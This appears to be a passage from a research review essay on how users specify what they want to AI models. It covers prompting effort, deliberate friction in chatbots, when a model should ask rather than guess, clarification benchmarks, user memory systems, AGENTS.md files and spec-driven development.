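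Other students left without complaining. ChatGPT recommended to one student a young-adult novel that didn't exist, with a plot summary and publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookstores and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust. They may be right, but the log would look the same if the student had stopped for some other reason.

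Neither study directly tests whether frustration predicts giving up. Tie and colleagues noted sighs and complaints, but used them to distinguish passing annoyance from a decision to stop. In the students' logs, conversations in which the student corrected ChatGPT ran much longer than ordinary ones. A complaint may therefore mean that the user still hopes for a better answer. If so, a company that looks only for complaints could miss users who have already given up.

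Surveys can reach people who don't complain in logs, but only if they answer. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* covers 234 students, of whom about 30 described a difficulty with prompting. Besides the 40% of these students who mentioned a mismatch between prompt and intent, about seven (23.3%) had trouble formulating the prompt, about five (16.7%) mentioned repeated revisions or lost context, and about four (13.3%) mentioned checking facts. One student wrote that after repeated requests for revisions the AI "becomes confused" and its work gets worse, much as the developer using GPT-5.1 found.

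By contrast, 72.2% of all the students agreed that they could refine a prompt after the first response to get a better result. These answers don't establish whether most of them found prompting easy, because the students rated their own ability without demonstrating it, and the question about difficulties was optional and came at the end of the questionnaire. The survey also had no question about how often they became frustrated or gave up.

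### Writing, waiting, reading and checking

Workload scores and total times combine writing the prompt, waiting for the answer, reading it and checking it. A change that reduces the effort or time spent on one of these steps can increase it on another. For example, a model that fills in more of what the prompt leaves out may save the user some writing but leave more to check.

Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring how long people spend writing prompts. In their experiments with simple tasks, writing took up 56% of participants' time with AI. Participants had little to read in these tasks, and reading and checking a long report would probably take a much larger share of the time.

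Brandebusemeyer and colleagues recorded developers' screens but report only the total time for each task. Developers who didn't use Copilot took just under six minutes on average. Developers who used only its chat were faster if they sent up to six prompts, and mostly slower if they sent more. The researchers suspect that the slower developers spent time refining their prompts. But difficult tasks also lead people to send more prompts, and each prompt brings another answer to read.

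Tie and colleagues' recordings show that reading ChatGPT's answers can be tiring. When participants asked for a small edit, ChatGPT often rewrote the whole program, and they had to find what had changed. One participant wanted to give up while searching the code for the right place. Helpful and unhelpful answers were about equally long, so length alone was not the problem, and a long answer can be easy to use if the reader knows where to look.

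An experiment can better separate effort, time and frustration by increasing one of them. Chen and Gero (2026) did this in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. Each of 24 people wrote eight short answers to essay questions, one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and six with chatbots that put a deliberate obstacle in their way. The table shows how much each obstacle raised people's sense that the writing was their own, from the ordinary chatbot's average of 2.00 on a five-point scale.

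| Obstacle | What the chatbot did | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and limited the reply to about half the prompt's length | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Made the user draft an answer before it replied | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
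| Less is More | Replied with one sentence per turn | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 |

All six obstacles increased workload and frustration. Frustration rose most with Think Multiplier (7.58 points), which mainly added writing, and Timer Lockout (7.54 points), which interrupted reading. User Echo also added writing, since people had to draft their own answer, but it raised frustration by only 2.29 points.

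People therefore seem to have minded writing more only when the extra words brought them little in return. One participant said that writing 100 words to get back 50 was "not a good trade-off", and another felt they were writing "things for the sake of writing things". But Think Multiplier also shortened the replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the annoyance came from the 20-word minimum.

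None of these studies measures the burden of waiting on its own. Chen and Gero considered making people wait for each reply, but rejected long delays because these might feel like a punishment. Waiting for an agent wastes time mainly when the agent has misunderstood the request and has to redo an hour's work.

### When the effort is useful

The effort of specifying can also benefit the user. Someone who spends ten minutes deciding what a toast should say has done some of the work of writing it. Making specification easier could remove some of this useful thinking.

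In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) ran two experiments in which people wrote short stories themselves or wrote prompts of various lengths for an AI. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more strongly that the story was theirs. Their comments suggest that they thought more about the prompt and often added plot details. Joshi and Vogel think part of the effect arose because the finished story was closer to the prompt, which would mean it contained more of the writer's own ideas.

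The researchers also designed a submit button that users had to hold down longer when their prompt was short, which got people to write more. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), a later study of such techniques, again found that people felt more ownership as their prompts grew longer.

Feeling that a story is one's own doesn't make it better or closer to what the writer wanted. People may also value something more just because they worked hard on it. Chen and Gero also tested memory, which is less open to this objection. After doing some arithmetic as a distraction, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for answers written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for those written with Elenchus and 0.88 for those written without AI.

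Five of the six obstacles improved people's memory of the text, which could matter to someone who has to defend an argument or give a toast without notes. The exception was User Echo, where people drafted an answer but the chatbot then offered a fairly complete text that they could use as it was. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing an idea at the start may not be enough if the user can then adopt the rest without much thought.

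Think Multiplier and Elenchus also roughly doubled the time people took, from 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot to more than six. With each of the six obstacles, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. Participants didn't rate their own performance significantly higher despite the extra effort, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of the answers. For an 80-word answer, someone who mainly wants to think the question through might do better to write without AI.

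The same obstacle could help one person and hinder another. One participant found that Elenchus's questions gave useful directions for thinking. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so more questions got in the way. People who used Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal complained that they were thinking about how to keep the text visible instead of what to write.

A minimum prompt length can make people type more without getting them to specify more about what they want. To reach Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum, one participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had already written.

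Tankelevitch and colleagues think it plausible that having to write explicit instructions trains people to notice their goals and break up their tasks, provided they don't give up first. They add that there are probably better and more pleasant ways to teach these skills. They also cite research in which writers found it much harder to write explicit instructions than to let a model work from their text, because they had to switch from thinking about the story to thinking about the instructions. This weakens the case that the effort is useful training, since thinking about how to instruct a model isn't the same as thinking about the work.

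The person writing Taylor's toast would have to decide between golf and friendship with or without AI, so having to choose when writing the prompt may help them. But trying five synonyms for "warm" to see which one the model responds to contributes nothing to the speech. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to choose for themselves when to face extra effort, with a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and helping directly, or obstacles that they could turn on and off.

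## When should a model ask instead of guessing?

A model can save users some of the work of specifying what they want by asking for a missing detail, but each question takes some of their time. Asking is one of four ways to respond to an unclear request. The table shows what each might look like for "Write a toast for Taylor".

| Response | Example | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | Writes a wedding speech | Notice the mistake, work out what caused it and correct it |
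| Guess and state the assumption | Writes a wedding speech, with a note that it assumed a wedding | Read the note and correct it |
| Ask | Asks what the occasion is | Know the answer and type it before seeing any text |
| Show a draft or several options | Offers short openings for a wedding, a birthday and a retirement | Read the openings and choose one |

If a model states its assumption and gets it wrong, the user doesn't have to search for the mistake but still has to wait for the wrong speech. Offering options helps someone who can recognise the right speech but can't describe it, though it gives them more to read than a question would.

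People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in a task where one person tells another what to build. It found that the builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on what they presumed it meant. One builder acted on the phrase "the same thing" without asking what it meant, then discovered that a lot of the work needed mirroring.

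### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model's likeliest reading is right, R the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and q the cost of answering a question. Guessing costs (1 − p)R on average, while asking costs q every time. The model should therefore ask when

(1 − p)R > q

Suppose a wrong toast wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes one minute. If the model is 80% sure of its reading, guessing loses four minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure, guessing loses only 0.6 minutes on average, so it should guess. The two choices take the same time on average when the model's confidence is 1 − q/R, where q is the time a question takes and R is the time a wrong toast wastes. Here that is 95%.

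A wrong guess wastes more of the user's time when an agent works unattended on a long task. If an agent spends an afternoon on the wrong report and the user loses three hours, a guess that is 97% likely to be right wastes 5.4 minutes on average. If asking would take one minute, guessing is better only when the agent is more than 99.4% sure.

But interrupting someone in the middle of other work can also raise q. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking a question during a long task: it breaks the user's concentration, it delays the work until the user replies, and too many questions reduce trust. If an interruption takes up ten minutes, the agent should guess when it is more than 94.4% sure. The best time to ask is usually before the work starts, when the user is still at the keyboard and there is nothing to redo.

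The rule also assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. Suppose users catch nine wrong guesses in ten and fix each in 20 minutes, but lose five hours to each one they miss. They then lose an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300, or 48 minutes, per wrong guess. If a guess is 97% likely to be right, guessing loses the user 0.03 × 48, or 1.44 minutes, on average. The model should therefore ask, since a question takes only one minute.

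A user's answer may not settle what the model should do. If it does so with probability a, asking is worthwhile when a(1 − p)R exceeds q. In the 80% example, the answer has to settle it more than a quarter of the time. For users who haven't decided what they want, a may be close to zero. They may even make up an answer to get past the question, and the model will then treat it as a requirement. Showing these users a few openings would probably be more useful than asking.

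The probability p that the model has understood the request correctly is the hardest quantity to estimate. Richter and Papadakis found that a model can interpret a request the same way ten times out of ten and still miss what the user meant. A model that based its confidence on this consistency would often set p close to 1 and guess.

### Noticing that a request is unclear

A model also has to notice that a request is unclear and then act on that. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested these two abilities separately on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The ten models tested were old by 2026 and included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5. The paper mostly describes its two Claude models as version 3.5, but one table lists version 4.5.

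When Su and Cardie told the ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the questions instead, none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, and seven asked on fewer than 1%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it. The data clearly support the claim that models often don't show it, but the evidence that they recognise it is weaker. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions but also 62% of the clear ones, so much of its apparent recognition may have been a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. The instruction to answer directly probably also discouraged the models from asking.

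Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made most models even less likely to ask. The rate at which the Claude Haiku model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. A passage about one production of *Annie* contains an answer to the question, but no information about which production the user had in mind.

Coding agents can find some missing details for themselves, so they need to judge which ones to ask about. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on 500 real software problems. GPT-4o shortened each problem report, often removing code and error messages. It also played a user who had the full report and could answer questions about it.

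The agents almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave them either a full or a shortened report, with varying encouragement to ask. Claude Sonnet 4, which did best, asked questions on 82% of the shortened reports and only 3% of the full ones when told that questions were critical to success. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked questions on 56% of the shortened reports.

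The same encouragement had very different effects on other models. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, however strong the wording. Under the strongest wording, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for about 94% of the shortened reports, but also for about 93% of the full ones. Adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to a prompt may therefore do nothing, or make the model ask questions whether or not it needs to.

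When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required six models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more of the shortened problems. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked, averaging 75 instead of 65. The simulated user could also tell the models which files needed changing, but many people who report bugs could not.

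### Asking during a long task

Pu and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 on longer tasks, including office work, code repair and work that required several software tools. They created 285 incomplete versions of the instructions by removing one or two details from them. They ran agents on each version to see whether the missing details mattered, then repeated the tests after giving the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user.

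The table shows how often each model asked and how many percentage points the question tool added to its success rate. A model succeeded if at least one of three attempts met every requirement for passing.

| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Asked in 97%, gained 32 | Asked in 87%, gained 6.5 | Asked in 81%, gained 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Asked in 73%, gained 32 | Asked in 79%, gained 5.9 | Asked in 11%, gained 0 |
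| Claude Opus 4.5 | Asked in 73%, gained 31 | Asked in 48%, gained 7.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Asked in 63%, gained 26 | Asked in 18%, gained 4.8 | Asked in 12%, gained 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Asked in 50%, gained 21 | Asked in 32%, gained 4.2 | Asked in 0%, lost 1 |

On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 100% of the time with complete instructions, 47% when details were missing, and 78% when details were missing but it could ask a user. The larger gains in the table are convincing, but some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. For example, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions during code repair, yet its average score for partial progress was seven points higher when it had the question tool.

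Most of these models asked questions far more often on the tool-use tasks than the research agents tested by Wen, Dong and colleagues did. One likely reason is that Pu and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated tool for asking. The agents in AM-BENCH seldom asked about missing constraints, but those constraints were limits on what the agents could open. In *LHAW*, a constraint might define what counts as a "top" customer, which changes the result. When constraints were missing from the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 33% of the time without questions and 78% with them.

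Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. They suggest that agents may recognise the gap more easily when the detail is left out altogether.

They also came close to testing the ask-or-guess rule by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how welcome questions would be. In one version, a supervisor was waiting to answer questions and did not want the model to guess. In another, a busy executive wanted to be interrupted only if a guess would lead to a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for progress on the tasks was 39.3% without questions, 64.9% with the supervisor and 56.0% with the executive.

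By a rough estimate, the executive's 124 questions added 16.7 points across 300 runs, or about 40% of a task per question. The supervisor's additional 142 questions added another 8.9 points, or about 19% of a task each. Gains of this size could easily justify asking a question about a task that takes a day, but perhaps not about one that takes two minutes.

The model also asked more when the missing information was more important. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when agents always failed without the information and the supervisor was available, and 0.22 when agents could reliably infer it and the user was the executive. So the number of questions depended somewhat on both R and q, although Pu and colleagues did not measure either in minutes.

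### What makes a question useful

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but did not always gain the most from them. On the tool-use tasks, it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet. Among runs that included questions, an LLM judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of its runs and that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its runs.

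The fault the judge found most often was packing several questions into one. Combined questions may be harder to answer, but a busy user may prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

A model can ask fewer questions if it looks for the answers first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude explored the code before asking about what it could not find there. Qwen tended to ask immediately, including about details already in the code.

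Users also need to be able to answer the model's questions. DeepSeek-V2 asked about technical details of the solution that users often didn't know. Someone who reports that a button doesn't work can usually say what happened when they pressed it, but not which function should handle the error.

A good answer helps only if the model uses it. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. It succeeded on 52% of the problems where it obtained file locations and 55% of the others, though it may have asked for locations on harder problems.

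### Why training can favour an immediate answer

Su and Cardie suggest that models answer immediately because human raters reward responses that seem helpful. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose a user asks a model to write a toast, and the model is 80% sure what kind they want. A rater sees only the model's first response and gives 1 point for the right kind of toast and 0 for anything else. Guessing earns 0.8 points on average, while asking about the occasion earns 0 because the model hasn't written a toast yet. Training on these scores would teach the model to guess even when a question would save the user time.

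The incentive changes if the model is scored at the end of the conversation. Suppose a wrong guess still scores 0 and each question subtracts 0.05 points, matching the earlier ratio of one minute to 20. A model that asks and then writes the right toast scores 0.95, compared with the 0.8 it would average by guessing. If it were already 97% sure, guessing would average 0.97 and be the better choice.

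Developers can train a model to ask useful questions by having it talk to a simulated user with a hidden intent, scoring the final result, and giving the earlier turns credit for it. The model then becomes more likely to ask questions that lead to better results, even though asking them completes none of the task.

Researchers have already trained models to handle unclear requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite one system that uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to improve decisions about human intervention. They also cite work on training models to clarify requests in conversation, but note that those requests typically lack only one detail. They judge that such training handles ambiguity more robustly than methods applied only when the model is running, though those methods need fewer resources.

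The result of training on whole conversations depends heavily on the simulated user. If that user answers instantly and always knows the answer, asking has almost no downside, and the model may learn to ask too many questions. A realistic simulated user would sometimes reply "I don't know", change its mind, or leave before answering.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published rules have moved from simply telling models to ask towards letting them guess where it is safe. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. By February 2025, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

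The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that when intent is unclear, a model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can. It should state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate, but avoid trivial questions by assuming the user's goals and preferences are like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This spares most people a question, but people with unusual tastes have to explain what they want, as in the model of Castro and colleagues. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to these rules.

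The rules for agents are more cautious. For long tasks, OpenAI wants the model and user to agree on what the agent may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent replies with a short plan that assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, then asks for corrections before booking anything. The user can settle several details with one reply and doesn't have to think of them all in advance.

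In another example, a user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The agent offers to show a list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving lowers R in the ask-or-guess rule because the user can easily recover an email that the agent archived by mistake.

The *Model Spec* also warns that if an agent asks for too many trivial confirmations, users may get used to approving everything. So besides taking a few seconds to answer, an unnecessary question can make the user less likely to read the next one carefully.

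Anthropic uses its constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The constitution tells Claude to infer a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* starts from what an average person would want. Both documents set similar limits on acting on those inferences. Claude need not fix every extra bug it points out, and OpenAI's model may suggest how to approach a difficult colleague but must not message the colleague itself.

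### Asking with pictures

Written questions are less useful when users can't describe what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks users to choose between pictures instead. If a user starts with "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show versions with mountains, a backpack, boots or a trail. After each choice it updates a list of requirements, which the user can edit, and turns the list into a prompt for an image generator.

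An LLM proposes features that the user hasn't specified and estimates how likely each option is. The system then picks the question with the highest value of

α × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the user wants option i, H is the system's uncertainty in bits, and α is how much the feature affects the match with the user's intent. If four main elements are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If the system is 95% sure that the user wants a plain background and the only alternative is a patterned one, H is only 0.29 bits. The system therefore asks about the main element first, unless the background matters about seven times as much. Like the ask-or-guess rule, the formula ranks a question highest when the system is unsure and a mistake would matter.

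In a test with simulated users and professional design tasks, most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and choosing them by formula added little. On one measure of similarity to the target picture, images from the original prompts scored 0.47, and images from prompts that a model rewrote without asking anything scored 0.51. The score rose to 0.60 when an LLM chose its own questions and to 0.61 when a formula chose them. On a second set of more everyday images, all four scores were between 0.66 and 0.68.

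Wen, Hegemann and colleagues then asked 128 people to create an image of their own design, such as a logo or a dream bedroom, in up to 15 minutes. Half used the picture questions and half wrote and revised prompts themselves. People who answered questions gave higher ratings for alignment, averaging a total of 21.84 compared with 18.23 on a scale from 4 to 28. The paper describes this as a 19.8% improvement, but the difference is about 15% of the scale's range.

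Besides rating whether the picture matched their intent, participants rated how well the system helped with the three gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues described, and with envisioning the result overall. Ratings improved significantly for all three gaps. On a seven-point scale, the average rose from 5.09 to 5.85 for the instruction gap and from 3.88 to 4.91 for the intentionality gap. This suggests the choices helped people form an idea as well as communicate one.

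The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly on any of the six NASA-TLX questions. A study of this size could miss a small increase, so the paper's claim in its summary that alignment improved "without increased workload" is slightly too strong. People in the question group answered about 10.6 questions and generated 5.7 images each. They rated 53% of the questions as useful on average, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

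One participant began with a 21-word description of a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds of images, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and strip lighting under the bed. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues describe the participant as discovering preferences by comparing pictures. The pictures may also have created some of those preferences, since the participant might never have wanted lights under the bed if the system hadn't offered them.

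## How far can interfaces, memory and stronger models take over the work?

Apart from asking questions, a system can suggest words the user has trouble finding, let the user show something instead of describing it, or store facts the user would otherwise have to repeat. These aids also give the user new tasks, such as choosing among suggestions or correcting a stored fact.

### Help with finding the words

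Users often find it easier to recognise a good option than to name it. Most of the design patterns that Nielsen (2025) collects in *Prompt Augmentation* rely on this. A style gallery shows pictures in different styles, so users can pick one without knowing its name. A prompt builder offers menus of options, such as camera movements for a video. The simplest pattern is a button that rewrites the prompt.

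Nielsen gave the image service Leonardo an 11-word prompt for a robot that looks puzzled because it doesn't understand a user's request. Leonardo expanded this to about 100 words, adding a chrome body, neon accents and an electric blue background. A user who dislikes the chrome can delete it, which is easier than writing a description from scratch. But Leonardo also specified a look that was both cartoonish and photorealistic, and it left out the reason for the robot's confusion. A user would have to read the whole prompt to notice these changes. Leonardo's rewrite was at least visible, whereas the participants using DALL-E 3 lost more than half of the model's benefit to a rewrite they couldn't see.

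Nielsen illustrates these patterns but doesn't test them. Wan and colleagues ran a small experiment with Promptile, which suggests text from the user's past prompts. It splits old prompts into fragments, such as an instruction or a preferred format, and keeps those that seem to have worked. When the user starts typing, it puts the fragments that best match the new prompt in the prompt box, where the user can edit or delete them.

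Sixteen students each used AI to help read two papers about the same novel, once with Promptile and once with their own ChatGPT account and its memory. With Promptile they typed an average of 51 characters per task instead of 92, and they reported less frustration. But they didn't save time, as entering prompts took an average of 146 seconds with Promptile and 137 without it. Typing about 40 fewer characters saves perhaps 12 seconds, but choosing and pruning fragments took longer than that. Fifteen of the 16 students changed at least one suggestion.

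Wan and colleagues think that removing unwanted suggestions is less annoying than fixing a prompt after a bad answer, which would explain why frustration fell even though the time spent did not. The students also rated their own performance higher with Promptile, but nobody else assessed their work.

In *Prompt-with-Me*, Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi (2025) tested a prompt library built into a code editor. The library corrects wording and turns similar prompts into templates. Eleven developers gave it an average NASA-TLX workload score of 21 out of 100, which suggests it is easy to use, but the score doesn't measure how much work it saves.

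### Showing instead of describing

Some interfaces replace words with controls. ChatGPT has had a slider for reading level, running from kindergarten to graduate school, that most people can understand at a glance. Nielsen contrasts it with the "Stability" control in the voice generator ElevenLabs. He found by trial and error that lowering Stability makes a voice sound more excited. A control like this saves users from having to find the right word, but they have to find out what it does.

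An example can convey many details at once, including some the user couldn't name. For people who can't describe what they want, Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* recommends pointing the model to a reference, ideally source code, and saying what to look for. That instruction matters because examples also contain incidental details. Someone who supplies an old toast to show the right tone may get a new one with the same length and fishing jokes.

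In programming, the example may be an error message. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had the model Kimi K3 fix five software bugs, each described in several ways. One description was the output of a failing test, which a developer can paste in seconds. With the model's reasoning set to its minimum, this was the cheapest description to work from on four of the five bugs. On three of the bugs, it was longer than a full written specification.

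Smékal also found that concrete cases were more useful than general statements. Removing examples of an input and its expected result made the agent take 7.0% more turns (rounds of acting and reading the result), while removing a general statement of the same requirement made no measurable difference. The examples were longer than the general statement, so their length may have contributed. A developer can paste a failing test only after something has gone wrong, so failing tests don't help someone describe a program that doesn't exist yet.

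### What a system remembers about its user

A chatbot with memory stores facts from earlier conversations and, when the user writes a new prompt, adds the ones that look relevant. If it has stored the fact that the user shared an office with Taylor for twelve years, the user does not have to type that again.

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) argues that such facts are not enough, because two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Gulaya proposes a "behavioural specification", a profile of about 5,000 words that sums up how a person tends to reason and react. To test it, Gulaya built profiles of 14 historical figures from one half of each person's autobiography and wrote questions about the other half. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted how each person would respond, and five LLM judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5 against what the person had written.

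For the nine people the model had the least knowledge of, giving it a profile plus a list of extracted facts raised the average score by 0.89 points over giving it nothing. The profile alone raised it by 0.68. The entire first half of the evidence, on average about 25 times as long as the profile, raised it by 0.91.

Some of this gain has little to do with knowing the person. The scale gives 1 point for a refusal and 2 for a wrong prediction, so a model can improve its score by guessing more often. Hedged answers fell from 41.2% to 0.4% when the model had the profile and the facts. Another person's profile, chosen at random, raised scores by 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the person's own. A deliberately mismatched profile lowered scores by 0.25, so the profile's content does matter. Gulaya also develops the software that wrote the profiles, and no human judged the predictions.

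Gulaya then added the profiles to facts retrieved by commercial memory systems. With one of these, Supermemory, the average score hardly changed, but 57 of the 546 questions scored at least a point higher and 53 at least a point lower.

| Question about | What the person wrote | Facts only | Facts and profile | What the profile changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuzawa Yukichi's attitude to visiting friends whose households had a doubtful reputation | Visited without hesitation | 2.0 | 4.2 | A vague, cautious guess became a correct prediction |
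| How Yung Wing explained technical ideas to non-specialists | In plain words, with a list of machines | 4.2 | 1.8 | A plain answer became a theory about strategic mediation |
| How Zitkala-Ša would show acceptance of fate when facing execution | Calm and brave | 3.0 | 1.0 | The model refused to put words in her mouth |

Gulaya thinks profiles help when a question needs interpretation and do harm when the retrieved facts already contain the answer, but has not yet classified all the questions to check this. If that is right, a system would need to decide for each request whether to use the profile. For example, it would ignore a user's love of a good story when they ask for the address of Taylor's party.

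Models are not very good at judging which stored preferences apply to a request. When *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested them with several preferences at once, they fell about 40% short of people. In one example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and irrelevant words from the stored preferences, such as "reunion" and "lively", push the answer towards a party-like style and away from what the user wanted. Stronger models overused preferences more. The paper suggests that this is because they respond more to everything in their context, including details they should ignore.

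*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lists other failures that researchers now test for, including needlessly repeating what the system remembers and bringing information from one part of a person's life into another. Few people would want a detail from a conversation about their health to appear in a retirement speech.

A remembered preference can also go out of date. A user who asked for very short answers during a busy month may still be getting them a year later. *STALE* (2026) has 400 test cases where something about the user has changed but the old information can still influence the answer. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, found that current models have difficulty with changing preferences and with information users only imply.

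When a wrong assumption comes from memory, the user can't see its source in the prompt and may reword the request several times before checking the stored notes. Promptile's fragments are easier to check because they appear in the prompt box. One student said of a fragment, "I knew at a glance that this was something I had written."

Users also can't count on a system to use what they have told it. Gulaya gave five memory systems the same pool of facts and compared the ten facts that each ranked as most relevant to a question. In 35.9% of comparisons between two systems, their top ten had no facts in common.

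### Standing instructions for coding agents

Developers often keep standing instructions in a file, commonly called AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without such files. The files consistently made the agents take more steps and cost more to run. Developer-written files slightly raised the share of tasks solved and LLM-written files slightly lowered it, but neither change was statistically significant.

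The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to test more and explore more of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the extra cost at roughly 20% and warns against concluding that the files are useless, since helpful and harmful effects may have cancelled out. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit to correctness in three Python projects, although it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Supplying the context selectively did reduce needless runs of the full test suite.

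These studies measure whether the code works. A file that asks for the team's usual names and layout could save a developer a lot of tidying up without affecting that measure. The studies are therefore good reason to leave general advice out of such files, but they are weaker evidence on instructions that express a team's taste.

Standing instructions also pile up and can conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes transcripts in which a single request to its coding agent, Claude Code, included one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Someone has to find such conflicts and delete one of the instructions.

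### Specifications written before the code

In spec-driven development, the agent works from a specification written before the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, discussions on Reddit and an examination of 266 public software projects.

The documents typically cover what the software should do, how to check that it does, what happens in unusual cases and what is out of scope. Many also cover how to build it, down to data structures and versions of software libraries. In a sample of 1,000 documents classified by an LLM, 77.6% (weighted by type of document) included such implementation detail, although users of the two most popular tools are told to leave it out. People add it where they don't trust the agent, or where the agent can't infer something, such as how an internal system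 reports errors. These details go out of date quickly, because developers often reorganise code without changing what it does.

Agents usually write the first draft of a specification. People say what they want and review the result, though sometimes they do very little of either. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts in student projects that asked an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec." A specification written from those five words and the project's existing files can't contain much more of the student's intent than they did, so the model's defaults fill in the rest.

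Writing out the defaults is still useful if somebody reads them. Some practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that the agent's draft helped them see what they had not yet decided. A template did much the same for the developers in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment. But most of the practitioners who used other people's tools read only part of the specifications or had another agent review them. The user then loses the chance to catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it.

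Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit found that using specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long as direct prompting. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was better.

These documents also need careful wording. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) sets out 40 practices for writing them. One team interviewed for it writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

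A formal specification removes that kind of doubt by stating requirements in code or mathematics, so a computer can check the program against them. In *The Specification Spectrum*, the computer scientist Benjamin Livshits describes a range from a few tests to a complete mathematical proof. For a program that sorts numbers, an ordinary test checks that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. A property covers every possible list, for instance by requiring that no number in the result is larger than the one after it.

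Even this property, which Livshits uses as an example, is incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the result contain the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times. Most programmers would never think to say so, because it is part of what "sort" means to them.

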